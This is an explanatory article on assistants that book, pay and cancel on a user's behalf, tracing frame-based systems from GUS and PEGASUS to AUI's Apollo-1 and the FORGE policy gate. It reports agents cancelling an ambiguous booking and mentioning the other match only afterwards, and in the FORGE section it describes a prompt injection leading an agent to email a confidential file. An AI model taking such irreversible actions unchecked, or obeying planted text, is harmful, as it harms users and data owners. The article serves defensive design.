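# Rule-based assistants that act: booking, paying and cancelling on someone's behalf

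## What changes when an assistant acts instead of answering?

A chat assistant is a program that takes requests and replies in ordinary language. Many assistants only answer questions, but others change things in outside systems, such as by booking, paying for or cancelling a flight on someone's behalf. A person may check all, some or none of these steps. The fewer they check, the more important it is that something else keeps the assistant within bounds. One way to do this is to have ordinary software enforce explicit rules.

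Suppose a traveller types "move my Friday flight to Saturday". The airline's policy, meaning its written rules on what an assistant may do, determines what should happen next. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service assistants, includes a short policy for a simplified airline. Flights on a basic economy ticket can't be changed, while those on other tickets can, as long as the origin, destination and type of trip stay the same. An assistant that only answers would explain these rules. The traveller would then go to the airline's site and make the change, or discover there that the ticket does not allow it.

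An assistant that acts first finds the traveller's profile and reservation, then searches for Saturday flights. These steps are lookups, which read the airline's database without changing it. The assistant then lists the details of the change, asks for an explicit yes, and alters the booking only after getting it. Altering the booking is an action, a step that changes something outside the conversation. Six of the thirteen tools that Yao and colleagues gave their airline assistant can change the database. These six book, cancel, send a compensation voucher, or alter the flights, bags or passengers on a reservation.

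The assistant reaches the database through tool calls, which are structured requests to outside software. Each call has a name and arguments. For example, update_reservation_flights takes the reservation number, the new flights and the card to charge. In most current assistants, these calls are written by a language model, a neural network trained on text that produces its output by sampling likely continuations. The same user request can therefore lead to slightly different tool calls at different times. This variation mostly affects the wording when the assistant explains baggage rules, but in a tool call it can change which flight is booked.

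Before making the change, the assistant has to establish who the traveller is, which reservation they mean, that the ticket is not basic economy, that the route stays the same, how the traveller will pay any difference, and that the traveller has agreed. The airline's software checks some of this. If the assistant names a card that is not in the traveller's profile, for example, the call returns an error. The software does not check the fare rule, and Yao and colleagues warn the assistant of this in the policy text. A rule that the airline would regard as absolute therefore exists only as a sentence in the model's instructions. If the model overlooks that sentence, the database accepts the change and a basic economy passenger flies on Saturday.

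Some products sit between assistants that answer and assistants that act. Skift's *The Hidden Hurdle in AI Travel Planning* (2026) describes travel apps inside ChatGPT and Claude that can return prices and booking buttons. The assistant looks up the information, and a person presses the button.

### Wrong answers and wrong actions

A wrong answer can do real damage, but only once somebody relies on it, and there is usually time to notice the mistake first. A traveller who is wrongly told that a basic economy ticket can be changed will find out at the airline's site. A wrong action takes effect at once, so if the assistant cancels a trip that the traveller meant to keep, the traveller finds out only afterwards. Under the *τ-bench* policy, the refund then takes five to seven business days, and in the meantime the traveller may have to buy a new ticket at the current price.

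How bad a mistaken action is depends a good deal on whether anyone can undo it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) sorts tools by four effects. A "pure" tool computes something from its arguments alone, and a "read" tool looks at the state of a system without changing it. A "write" tool makes a change that can be corrected later, while a "destructive" tool makes one that can't be undone. A flight change is hard to classify this way, because whether it can be reversed depends on the fare and on who else wants the original seat.

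Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give a stricter test, with three conditions for restoring things exactly. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. The party on whose authority the assistant acted must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it. A flight change should meet the first condition, since airlines keep booking records. It will often fail the other two, because the traveller cannot retake the Friday seat without the airline's consent, and a stranger may have bought it within the hour. The traveller can then only be compensated, for example with a refund, and Waghmare and Sufi point out that the existence of a refund does not show that it covers all the consequences.

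They also gave draft grades to 536 tools that assistants can call. Of the 203 tools not graded harmless, they put 115 in the least recoverable class. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 were changed to a grade that is harder to recover from. The figures are a poor guide to how often real mistakes are permanent, but they show that two careful readings of the same tool can differ on whether its effects are reversible.

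An action can also use up a limited allowance. In one of the shop tasks in *τ-bench*, a customer wanted to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order, but the shop allowed only one exchange per order. The assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, got the customer's approval to exchange the keyboard and did so. It then got approval to exchange the thermostat, but received an error when it tried. The customer had agreed to every step without knowing about the limit. If the assistant had only been describing how exchanges work, it could have added the missing rule in its next message.

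Repetition matters in a similar way. Asking twice about the baggage allowance is harmless, but sending the same payment twice may charge the traveller twice. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind a common standard for connecting assistants to tools, lets a tool's maker label it as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or reaching outside systems. A tool with no labels is treated as risky on all four counts. An assistant's software can use the labels to decide when to ask for confirmation. However, the labels are only hints. A tool labelled read-only can still delete files, and the project tells developers to use other means for real guarantees.

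If a traveller has two Friday flights, an assistant that only answers questions can describe both, but one that acts has to pick one or ask, and some pick. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested assistants on requests that could match more than one record. In one setting with an irreversible instruction, the model Qwen3.5-27B went ahead in some runs, and in 63% of those its closing message mentioned the other match, after the cancellation had gone through. Mentioning it before cancelling would have let the user choose. Telling assistants to ask more often would not fully solve the problem, because some already ask too much. Asking about everything is safe enough, but it saves the traveller little effort over using the website. Given a clear instruction and the record in plain view, Mistral Large 3 acted only 8% of the time, Gemini 3.8 Flash 23% and Kimi K2.5 44%.

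Actions also affect people who were not part of the conversation. In the *τ-bench* airline, a reservation can hold up to five passengers, who must all be on the same flights. If one passenger asks to move a Friday flight, the change moves up to four companions too, whether or not anyone has asked them. The airline then has seats to resell, the card company has a charge to process, and a hotel may be holding a room for the wrong night.

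People in the trade expect more caution when an assistant acts. In *Seeking Value*, Mills (2026) quotes Andrew Jordan, technology chief of Travelport, which connects airlines to booking platforms, as saying that the "trust bar" rises sharply once a customer's money is at stake. The interview is part of a series presented by Cognizant, a technology supplier. Both companies have something to sell here, but that would, if anything, give them a reason to play down the need for trust.

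### The airline's assistant and the traveller's

It matters a great deal whose assistant this is once the interests of the traveller and the airline differ. An assistant's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. An airline's booking assistant talks to the traveller, but its principal is the airline. The traveller is the principal of a personal assistant that visits the airline's site. In *The Agentic Economy*, Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025) call companies' assistants "service agents" and consumers' assistants "assistant agents", and they imagine a market in which the two deal with each other directly.

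Under the compensation rules in *τ-bench*, certain passengers can get a voucher worth 100 dollars for each person on the booking when the airline cancels their flight. The airline's assistant can offer it only if the passenger complains and explicitly asks for compensation. That instruction is defensible for an assistant that works for the airline, but one that works for the passenger and knows the rule should ask for the voucher at once.

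The policies also differ in content. The airline's covers fares, refunds, identity checks and whatever regulators require. The traveller's might set a spending limit, exclude departures before seven in the morning, or name the one card that the assistant may use. If the Saturday flight costs 300 dollars more, the airline's assistant has met its obligations once it has stated the price and the traveller has agreed. The traveller's rules determine whether 300 dollars is too much. An employer's travel policy complicates this further because, as Mills notes, a request to book "within company policy" doesn't specify whose policy applies or which restrictions it contains.

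The two assistants also differ in their access to the booking system. An airline owns its system and can build the fare rule into it, so that no assistant can change a basic economy ticket, even by mistake. A personal assistant works from outside the system, often by simulating a person who points and clicks on web pages, where it sees only what the page displays. Rothschild and colleagues expect some businesses to resist these assistants, particularly businesses that depend on showing advertisements to people. The traveller also has to give the assistant personal and payment details, which creates a risk that the airline's own assistant does not add in the same form.

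The start-up Augmented Intelligence (AUI), which sells assistants to companies, bases its whole argument on whom an assistant works for. It says assistants that work for users can be flexible, because the user is present and will correct them, while assistants that work for organisations cannot, because nobody in the conversation will catch the error. Both claims seem too strong. A personal assistant that pays for a flight while its owner is asleep has no one to correct it either. And an airline assistant's customer is present, and under the *τ-bench* policy must say yes before any change to a booking. But the customer with the keyboard and the thermostat said yes twice. People can catch errors about what they want far more easily than errors about a policy they have never read, and AUI's customers, the companies, have most reason to fear the second kind.

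### The claim about rules

AUI first made its case publicly in September 2024. Its product, Apollo, was "neuro-symbolic", meaning it combined neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Data Phoenix reported that assistants built on Apollo could structure their reasoning by explicit rules. According to Digital Watch's *AI startup claims to enhance chatbot capabilities*, AUI promised chatbots that could perform tasks like booking flights as well as answer questions. AUI's chief executive, Ohad Elhelo, argued that language models were good with language but "have not proven themselves in decision making". In Globes' *Augmented Intelligence raises $10m, signs Google Cloud deal*, he asked how anyone could trust an automated agent to book a flight that lands in New York, with the window seat the customer wanted.

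This complaint was fair in 2024, when GPT-4o, the best model that Yao and colleagues tested, completed about 35% of their airline tasks. But the case for the remedy was thin. AUI disclosed little about how Apollo worked, and Digital Watch noted that some of Elhelo's claims, including the elimination of "hallucinations" (fluent but false statements), remained unproven.

*Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) reports that Booking.com launched an assistant in September 2026 that books trips, concert tickets and restaurants. Many consumers now hand purchases to general-purpose assistants, but United Airlines has banned AI agents from booking flights for travelers, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. On 12 November 2026 four companies, among them Travelport and Mastercard, announced that an AI travel agent had searched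 for, booked, paid for and ticketed a flight on a live airline system. FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026) adds that the user in this demonstration had approved the exact booking and price beforehand. A fixed check in Mastercard's system would have stopped the payment if the transaction had not matched that approval.

A rule-based core is the part of an assistant in which explicit, human-readable rules, not a language model, decide which actions may happen. Assistants can evidently book flights without one. AUI itself describes the dominant design of 2026 as a language model in a loop with tools, with the company's rules in its instructions, and so it has changed its pitch from assistants that can act to assistants that a company can trust to act. It is still unclear how far each design deserves that trust, and with how much supervision. One ambitious example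 is the assistant for disrupted trips that Glenn Fogel, who runs Booking.com's parent company, described in June 2026. According to Fortune (2026), a single "yes" from the traveller would rebook the journey, refund the cancelled leg and order a rental car.

In such an assistant, rules can choose the next action, with a language model used only to read and word messages, as in AUI's current system, Apollo-1. Alternatively, a language model can propose actions, and rules can allow or block each one before it runs.

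## How did rule-based assistants arrange trips before language models?

Programs in which rules choose every step are decades older than language models, and several of the early ones dealt with air travel. *GUS, A Frame-Driven Dialog System* (Bobrow, Kaplan and colleagues, 1977) described a program that played a travel agent for a client who wanted a simple return trip to a city in California. The program's design became the dominant industrial design for over 30 years, according to *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2026).

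### A form with blanks

GUS used frames, which are forms for one kind of task. The blanks on a frame are called slots. A frame for booking a flight has slots for the origin, the destination, and the dates and times of departure and arrival. Each slot can hold only one type of value, so a city slot must contain a city, and the day in a date must be a whole number from 1 to 31. Each slot also has a prewritten question, such as "From what city are you leaving?"

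To choose its next question, the program finds a slot that is still empty and asks the question that belongs to it (Jurafsky and Martin, 2021, *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems*). If one answer fills three slots, the program skips all three questions. Once it has enough information, it performs the task.

A slot can also have an attached procedure, which is code that runs automatically when the program stores a value in the slot or looks one up. Notes from Xerox PARC on KRL, a language for writing frames, list several kinds, including "BeforeFilled" and "WhenFilled", which are named for when they run. In one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, when a traveller names a destination, a rule copies that city into the hotel frame as the place to stay.

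The client in the printed GUS dialogue, who gave the name Dan Bobrow, began by asking to go to San Diego on 28 May, which filled the slots for destination and date. GUS asked what time he wanted to leave, and he replied that he had to be in San Diego before 10 am. An arrival time belongs in a different slot from a departure time, but GUS was still able to use it to offer a flight landing at 9:15. He asked about the next flight, learned that it landed at 10:00, and took the first one. GUS asked for a name for the reservation and then replied "I have confirmed the following flight", with the carrier, number, date, cities and times. Bobrow had never mentioned the departure city, San Jose, so the program presumably started with that slot already filled. GUS then arranged the return flight in the same way.

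GUS probably only looked up flights and did not book them, even though the word "confirmed" suggests a booking. Jurafsky and Martin describe GUS as asking questions until the frame was full and then reporting the results of a database query. They do not mention any reservation being sent to an airline.

### Speech and a real reservation system

Levinson and Shipley (1980), in *A conversational mode airline information and reservation system*, moved the travel agent from text to speech. Their Bell Laboratories system had three levels. The first recognised words from their sound, the second analysed the grammar, and the third worked out the meaning and controlled the voice that answered. A companion article, *A Conversational-Mode Airline Information and Reservation System Using Speech Input and Output* (1980), traces the project to an earlier flight information system that had only a word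 recogniser and a voice unit, yet could hold a limited dialogue. Levinson and Shipley say that users could ask about timetables and make reservations. Their summary mentions no link to an airline's computers, so it is unclear whether any reservations were actually made with an airline.

In *PEGASUS*, Zue, Seneff and colleagues (1994) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology connected a speech program to EAASY SABRE, an American Airlines service that let subscribers look up and reserve flights from their personal computers. They did not change the service. PEGASUS filled a frame from the spoken request and turned it into the same coded command that a subscriber would have typed, such as /schedule,BOS,SFO,21OCT,1 for flights from Boston to San Francisco on 21 October.

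Seneff used PEGASUS to book a trip to a workshop near San Francisco. The booking took nine exchanges and about five minutes, much of it spent waiting for the airline's system.

| Exchange | What the traveller supplied | What PEGASUS did next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Origin Boston, destination San Francisco | Asked for the date |
| 2 | 20 October | Queried EAASY SABRE and listed flights |
| 3 | Nonstop, on United | Narrowed the list to three flights |
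| 4 | The third flight, at 5:10 pm | Listed fares and asked for a fare class |
| 5 | Coach discount | Listed three such fares and asked again |
| 6 | The cheapest | Announced the booking of flight 93 and asked for the return date |
| 7 | Sunday | Worked out that this was 24 October and listed United flights back |
| 8 | Nonstop, in the morning | Found one, flight 92 |
| 9 | That flight | Entered the reservation and retrieved the itinerary |

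PEGASUS needed an origin, a destination and a date before it could look anything up. The first request supplied two of them, so the program prompted for the third. When Seneff said "book" in the fourth exchange, the fare slot was still empty, so PEGASUS prompted for that before continuing. The log ends with a reservation and a price of 488 dollars, but no payment.

It also shows no final yes-or-no question for either flight, and this was deliberate. A traveller could say "scratch that", which made PEGASUS discard the last request and, if that request had been a booking, send the airline a cancellation. Zue and colleagues thought that because requests were so easy to undo, the program could act without constantly asking for approval.

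Eight members of the research group tried to use PEGASUS to book ten round trips that they actually needed, and completed seven. Three people who knew the system well averaged 10 requests per booking, while three newcomers averaged 34. In one failure, PEGASUS booked the wrong return flight, so the traveller cleared the conversation and started over, but this did not cancel his first outbound booking with the airline. He got the flights he wanted the second time, but EAASY SABRE could not reconcile the double booking. Another traveller picked an unsuitable fare and failed to cancel it properly, and PEGASUS kept enforcing that fare's restrictions after he had asked for a different one. Ten attempts by the developers and their colleagues are a small sample that favours the system.

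### Fixed paths and plans

Most commercial speech systems at the turn of the century were more rigid than PEGASUS. McTear (2002), in *Spoken Dialogue Technology*, explains that they used finite-state control, in which the designer fixes the steps in advance and each answer leads to a prepared next step. In one of his examples, the system asks for a destination, recognises "London", and confirms it with the caller. It then asks for the day, mistakes Friday for Sunday, and asks again when the caller says no. Since the designer knows roughly which words to expect at each step, even a weak speech recogniser has a fair chance of getting them right. But if a caller answers the first question with "London on Friday around 10 in the morning", the system has no prepared step for that answer. A frame handles it easily because its slots can be filled in any order.

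Trips with several stops are much harder to handle with a fixed map. *Talk'n'Travel* (Stallard, 2000) describes a telephone system for planning such trips, part of a research programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Callers could add a flight, drop one or revise an earlier one at any point, and Stallard judged that a network covering all this would be "almost unboundedly large". He instead used a plan-based agenda, a stack of goals and actions in which the program always works on the top item.

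If the top item on the stack is a goal, such as completing the itinerary, the program replaces it with the steps of a hand-written plan: get the route, choose a flight, arrange the hotel and car, and check for another leg. If the top item is an action, such as asking for the destination, the program first checks whether the action's purpose has already been achieved and whether the action is still relevant, so it doesn't ask for a city the caller has already named. When the caller asks a question, the program puts an answer on top of the stack, gives it, and returns to the plan underneath.

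Talk'n'Travel could also negotiate a little. In Stallard's sample dialogue, a caller wanted to fly on Continental before 10 am, but there was no such flight. The program looked for the closest alternative by adding up penalties for the conditions each flight failed to meet. Each penalty depended on how important the condition was and how badly the flight missed it. The program then offered a Continental flight at 10:10.

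Despite this flexibility, Talk'n'Travel changed nothing outside the conversation. It searched a fixed copy of real flight data covering 40 US cities and was still being connected to a commercial travel site. PEGASUS managed conversations more simply but could do more outside them.

In the 2010s, Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa and the Google Assistant brought frames to consumers. According to Jurafsky and Martin, all three used the design in various forms, and digital assistants could give directions, control appliances, find restaurants and make calls. These were real actions, but smaller than booking a trip. An alarm needs little more than a time, and its owner can cancel it before it rings, whereas PEGASUS had to collect a route, two dates, two flights and a fare before it could reserve a trip.

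### Why people could let them act

It was reasonable to let PEGASUS reserve seats on a real airline in 1993 because its programmers had written every kind of command it could send and limited the values that could fill the blanks in each one. The speech recogniser might still mistake one city for another, which could put a traveller on the wrong plane, but a misheard sentence could not produce a new kind of command.

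PEGASUS also checked preconditions, which are facts that must be established before an action may run. Before trying to book a flight, it confirmed that the flight was available and checked the fare for restrictions, such as limits on the return date. Zue and colleagues added these checks because EAASY SABRE would otherwise have started a complicated exchange of its own, but the checks also prevented bad bookings.

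Many other systems asked the user to confirm the details. Jurafsky and Martin distinguish explicit confirmation, in which the program reads the details back and asks whether they are right, from implicit confirmation, in which it includes them in the next question, as in "When do you want to travel to Shanghai?" Explicit confirmation makes mistakes easier to correct, but it is slow and awkward. A system can choose between the two based on the speech recogniser's confidence. With three thresholds α < β < γ, it rejects a sentence that scores below α, confirms explicitly from α up to β, implicitly from β up to γ, and not at all from γ upwards. For an assistant that acts, the problem is that this scheme doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do. An order to cancel a trip would go through without confirmation if it scored above γ, just as a question about the timetable would.

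Reading the details back also helps only if the traveller is listening. In a transcript from the LDC, an archive of language data, someone calls a demonstration of a travel system by the research institute SRI and asks for a trip from Baltimore to Atlanta. The recogniser wrongly adds "to Portland", and the program asks whether the caller wants to fly from Baltimore to Portland. The caller replies "that is correct yes". A caller to a demonstration has less reason to pay attention than someone buying a ticket, but Stallard found the same problem when 11 people each tried to plan a three-city trip with Talk'n'Travel. Eight succeeded. The main cause of failure was that the program misrecognised or misinterpreted something and so recorded the wrong trip. It announced every change it made, but people could not always correct the errors and sometimes did not notice them. In Stallard's sample dialogue,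 the program announces the return flight as Boston to Denver, which is the wrong way round, and the caller carries on, though this may just be a misprint.

### Why they stayed narrow

When a caller answered "that is correct yes", the SRI program apologised and asked the caller to say yes or no. Hand-written language rules often failed in this way because they covered only the wordings that somebody had thought of. Jurafsky and Martin's example pattern for setting an alarm recognises "wake me", "set an alarm", "get me up" and a few close variants, but it would miss "I have to be awake by six". The two consider such rules precise but slow and expensive to write, and Phoenix, a research system of the 1990s, had thousands of them. Many companies later trained statistical models to pick out slot values, though somebody still had to design the frames.

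Changes of mind were harder still. The program had to detect that a sentence was a correction, work out which slots it affected, and undo whatever had followed from the old values. The traveller with the unsuitable fare got stuck at the last step. Speech made things worse, because people correcting a machine tend to talk louder, slower or with exaggerated stress. In an early system called TOOT, the recogniser's word error rate was twice as high on corrections as on other sentences.

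Every path also required work from someone. PEGASUS needed more than thirty dialogue states to book flights through a single service. For most of its first year or so it handled fewer than 60 cities, and then about 220, while EAASY SABRE had flights for nearly 2,000. When the cheap fare from the outbound flight was not available on the return, the traveller could change the flight, the date or the fare, but PEGASUS had no good way to present those choices. Stallard's penalties dealt with a similar problem, but only after someone had decided how much weight to give an airline preference relative to a departure date.

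To handle a request like "move my Friday flight to Saturday", programmers would have had to add another frame, with slots for the old booking and the new date, and a rule for each kind of ticket that forbids the change. Later designs use a neural model for the language and rules for the decisions. Programmers no longer have to list all the ways to say yes, but someone still has to write the ticket rules.

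## How does a rule-based core control what an assistant does?

A traveller who bought a basic economy ticket 30 hours ago writes "please cancel my Friday flight". The simplified airline in τ²-bench, a newer version of *τ-bench*, lets travellers cancel any ticket within 24 hours of booking. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) lists the exceptions to this limit. A traveller may cancel later if the ticket is for business class, if the airline has cancelled the flight, or if they have insurance and need to cancel because of health or weather. This traveller meets none of these conditions, so the assistant should refuse. Whether it does depends on which part of its software makes the decision.

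### A language model in a loop with tools

In the usual design, a short program runs a language model in a loop. *Agent Loop*, a page in the manual for the assistant-building toolkit Strands Agents, describes the steps. The program gives the model the conversation so far and checks whether the output contains a tool call. If it does, the program runs the tool and gives the model the result. The loop ends when the model produces a final reply with no tool call.

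For the cancellation, the model might first look up the traveller's profile and then the reservation, which shows what time it was booked yesterday. It then has to work out how long ago that was, check the 24-hour rule and its exceptions, and either refuse or call cancel_reservation. The model makes all of these decisions, and the program around it runs whatever call it produces. The 24-hour rule, like the fare rule, is only text in the model's instructions, and the traveller's pleas for an exception are part of the same input.

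AUI illustrates the weak points with hypothetical errors by a bank's assistant that handles disputed card charges. The model could refund a charge that is too old because it never checks the date, confuse two similar hotel charges, skip a compulsory referral to a human analyst because the customer sounded credible, or retry a refund and pay it twice. Each error involves a decision that the loop leaves to the model. AUI adds that a bank has thousands of rules, too many to fit in the instructions, so the model may be working from a selection that omits the relevant one. This is less of a problem for the test airline, whose policy is hundreds of lines long.

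Rules can control the assistant's actions in two ways. A deciding core replaces this loop and chooses the next action, while a gate keeps the loop and checks each action before it runs.

### Apollo-1, a core that decides

In AUI's Apollo-1, the core decides what to do, and the language model only reads and words messages. The only detailed account of the system is in AUI's own documents, which explain what the software does and why, but not how. In AUI's *Apollo-1* (2025), a "Symbolic Reasoner" planned the actions, operators could add fixed rules where they wanted them, and the system learned from feedback. In the 2026 documents, every customer instead gets the same unchanging model, and a company can alter its assistant only by editing a set of files.

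AUI calls these files an agent program. According to AUI's *The Agent Program*, they contain the facts the assistant can know, the systems that hold those facts, the actions it can take, and the conditions that must be met before it takes them. They don't include a general instruction about the assistant's goal or a map of the conversation. The core works out the order of steps each time from what the requested action needs.

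A fact is a single value of a fixed type, such as a date or a sum of money, and has a declared origin. AUI's *Vocabulary* permits four origins. The company's software can supply the fact when the conversation opens, such as a logged-in traveller's identity. The customer can state it, or the core can fetch it from a company system or compute it from other facts. An airline might let the traveller say which reservation they mean, but take the ticket class and booking time only from its reservation system. The core would then compute the age of the booking.

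These origins matter most when a customer says something untrue. *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, from SASY, which makes a rule-checking tool for assistants, describes a test in which a customer claims to have booked that morning, although the record shows that the booking is 13 days old. In an Apollo-1 program with these origins, the claim could not change the booking time. AUI also forbids any policy that depends on something a customer merely claims. The compiler, which checks the files before the assistant goes into use, treats such a policy as an error and does not build the assistant.

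This ban makes the airline's insurance exception hard to apply. The reservation shows whether the traveller has insurance, but usually only the traveller knows why they want to cancel. A policy could not rely on the traveller's claim to be ill, so the airline would need other evidence, perhaps a record from the insurer, or would have to refer the case to a person.

Computed facts hold much of what a company would call its rules. AUI's *Derivations* describes three main kinds: formulas, lookup tables, and ordered lists of conditions in which the first match applies. For example, an ordered list could label a claim "large" from 10,000 upwards, "medium" from 1,000, and "small" otherwise. The core recomputes these values on every turn, so a total stays up to date when the customer changes an order. In a fourth kind, meant for rare cases such as composing a search query, a language model produces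 the value. A policy that relied on such a value would be exposed to the model's mistakes.

Each action has its own entry. AUI's *Capabilities & Policies* shows one for cancelling a shop order. The entry lists the facts the action needs, the system it changes, and the details the customer must see before agreeing. A policy is a separate entry that sets a precondition for one or more actions. It also contains the wording of the refusal and sometimes an alternative to offer. An airline could attach its 24-hour rule to the cancellation action, with the exceptions written into the same condition. The compiler rejects a program in which a needed fact has no source, a decision table has a gap, or an irreversible action has no confirmation step.

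### One cancellation in six stages

AUI divides the handling of each customer message into six stages, which it calls read, establish, check, act, reply and seal. The walk-through below applies them to the traveller's cancellation, assuming the airline has written its program as described above.

In the read stage, the language model turns "please cancel my Friday flight" into a request for the program's cancellation action, with a description of the reservation. The model can fill in only the facts that the program declares. If the traveller has two Friday flights, the core looks for evidence that it can verify against the records before accepting the model's choice between them, although AUI does not explain how much evidence is enough.

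In the establish stage, the core collects the facts that a cancellation needs. It starts with the facts it already has, computes what it can from them, then queries the company's systems, and asks the traveller only for what the traveller alone can supply. Here the login identifies the traveller, the reservation system returns the ticket type (basic economy) and the booking time, and the core computes that the booking is 30 hours old. If the core can't find the reservation, the traveller gets a prewritten message saying so.

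The check stage compares these facts with the policies to decide whether to cancel. The language model does not make this decision. Thirty hours is more than 24 and no exception applies, so the core blocks the cancellation and selects the refusal the airline wrote for this rule.

The act stage runs only if the checks succeed. Suppose the traveller had booked 20 hours ago. The core would show the exact reservation and the refund, and wait for a yes. It stores the facts behind this proposal and asks again if any of them changes before the traveller answers. An unanswered proposal expires, so a "yes" to some later question can't trigger the cancellation.

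The core also checks that the change is allowed. A company can list the possible states of a record and the permitted moves between them. In the shop example, an order can go from delivered to returned, and the core blocks any move that the company has not listed. An airline could use the same kind of list to stop an assistant from cancelling a reservation that is already cancelled.

A second danger at this stage is repeating an action. If the connection fails after the airline has cancelled the ticket but before the core receives the answer, another attempt could trigger a second refund. AUI writes that its changes are "keyed", so that a retry counts as already done, but it does not describe the mechanism. Salesforce's *Prevent Record Duplication with Idempotent Record Writes* documents a common one, in which the sender attaches a unique key to the request and the server stores its response.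 If the same request arrives again, the server does not change the records again. This works only if the receiving system supports it, and Salesforce offers it for just one type of address in the interface concerned. An assistant connected to an old reservation system may have to check for itself whether the first attempt succeeded.

In the reply stage, the rules determine what to tell the traveller and the language model phrases it. Another check then compares the draft with the recorded facts, looking for problems such as a promise of money that nobody has paid. If the draft fails, the model may get one chance to correct it, or the core uses the company's own wording. AUI describes this check as mechanical, but does not explain how it recognises every way of implying that a refund is coming, which is a hard language problem, unlike finding a figure in a draft.

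The seal stage writes the record, which contains what the language model understood, which systems the core consulted and what they returned, the result of every rule, and any change made. AUI's *Traces* includes a sample record for a customer who disputes a charge from 30 May. It shows the rule, "dispute_window", the reason, "the charge is older than eight days", and the comparison of two dates that failed. The core writes a record even if it crashes after making a change, so the assistant should not later deny an action it took.

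AUI argues that this record is the decision itself, not a description written afterwards. That is an advantage over asking a language model why it refused, since the model's explanation is newly generated text and may have little to do with the actual cause. If the traveller complains, the airline can point to the booking time, the system that supplied it, and the rule. The record also shows how the language model interpreted the message, but it can't show why.

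The design's main weakness remains that the language model will sometimes misread a request. AUI accepts this, but says that such a mistake results in a failed task rather than a breach of policy. However, if both Friday flights are eligible for cancellation, the core can cancel the wrong one without breaking any rule. The traveller's best protection is to check the flight details before saying yes.

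### When a fact is missing

Suppose the reservation system is down when the traveller writes. The core then has no booking date, which is different from having one that is too old. Ordinary software often fails to distinguish the two because it treats a missing value as zero or false. Apollo-1 uses three-valued logic, in which a statement can be true, false or unknown. When the statement is unknown, the outcome depends on whether the company wrote its rule as a requirement or a prohibition.

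| Rule | Fact is true | Fact is false | Fact is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires the fact | Action proceeds | Core blocks the action | Core blocks the action |
| Forbids the fact | Core blocks the action | Action proceeds | Action proceeds |

An airline could write its limit as "cancellation requires a booking no more than 24 hours old" or as "cancellation forbids a booking more than 24 hours old". The two mean the same in ordinary speech and give the same result whenever the core knows the booking time. If the reservation system is down and the core can't get the booking time, the first wording blocks the cancellation and the second allows it. AUI made this difference deliberately so that a company can choose what happens when a fact is unknown, but a small change of wording can therefore remove a protection without anyone noticing.

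One of AUI's examples shows how easily this could happen. Its imaginary bank forbids the assistant from discussing a transaction in an unverified session. According to the table, the assistant may discuss the transaction if nobody has established whether the session is verified. Presumably the bank's software always supplies that fact at the start, but "requires a verified session" would be a safer rule. In a comparison with competing products, AUI describes its rules as "fail-closed", meaning that they block the action when in doubt, but only the rules that require something work this way.

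### FORGE, a gate in front of the tools

In FORGE, the system that Palumbo and colleagues built, a language model still reads the messages, plans, and chooses tools. However, FORGE intercepts each action the model proposes, checks it against a set of rules, and either lets it run or blocks it. AUI objects that controls added around a language model are themselves probabilistic. This is a fair criticism of using a second language model to judge the first, but most of FORGE's rules are ordinary logic and always give the same answer for the same facts.

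FORGE intercepts actions by wrapping the functions that an assistant's software uses to run its tools. It also wraps some common libraries for sending web requests, because a tool might otherwise contact an outside service directly. When the model proposes cancel_reservation, the wrapper pauses the call and requests a verdict. Palumbo and colleagues measured a median wait of less than a millisecond, which a traveller would not notice.

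A verdict often depends on earlier events, so FORGE keeps an event graph. Each message, tool call and result is a point in the graph, and an arrow from one to another means that the later event may depend on the earlier one. In the cancellation, the traveller's message leads to a call that fetches the reservation, the call leads to a result, and all three lead to the proposed cancellation. FORGE can trace the arrows backwards from any action to find everything that might have influenced it. Since nobody can see which parts of a conversation a language model used, FORGE treats each output as depending on every message the model received. This can make it block too much, but a missing arrow would be worse, because FORGE could then miss a relevant event when it applies the rules.

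The graph allows rules that a check of a single call could not express. In one example from Palumbo and colleagues, an assistant reads a document from an outside supplier, opens a confidential file, and then tries to email someone outside the company. The document might contain a prompt injection, planted text that a language model mistakes for an instruction. FORGE labels the document untrusted and the file sensitive, and both labels travel along the arrows to the email. A rule blocks any outgoing message that carries both labels. Another of their rules stops a programming assistant from publishing code until a security scan has covered every recent edit. The graph records the order of events, so a scan run before the edits does not count.

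When an action comes up for a decision, FORGE assembles three kinds of facts: what the action is, who is behind it, and which earlier events led to it. It verifies identity itself from a credential such as a digital certificate, so the assistant's software cannot simply declare that it is acting for somebody else. It also waits until the rule evaluator has received all the events that the action depends on. Then it applies the rules in a fixed order of precedence:

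1. If any rule denies the action, FORGE blocks it, even if another rule allows it.
2. If no rule denies the action and at least one allows it, the action runs.
3. If no rule applies either way, FORGE follows a default.

The rules are in Datalog, a logic language in which a rule's conclusion holds if all of its conditions hold. A Datalog query always finishes with an answer, which matters when a traveller is waiting. Palumbo and colleagues' main rule for cancellations has five conditions.

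| Part of the rule | In plain words |
|---|---|
| `Deny(a) :-` | Block action *a* if all of the following hold |
| `Actions(a)` | *a* is an action that the assistant is proposing |
| `is_tool(a, "cancel_reservation")` | It is a call to the cancellation tool |
| `res_id = tool_arg(a, "reservation_id")` | Call the reservation number in that request res_id |
| `ReservationRetrieved(res_id)` | The assistant has already fetched that reservation |
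| `not CancellationAllowedFor(res_id)` | Nothing shows that the airline's policy lets this reservation be cancelled |

The rule blocks a request to cancel a reservation if the assistant has looked that reservation up and nothing shows that it may be cancelled. Other rules use the ticket class, the time of booking and the remaining exceptions to determine when a cancellation is allowed. Datalog has no built-in notion of time, so one of these rules has to compare the booking time with the current time.

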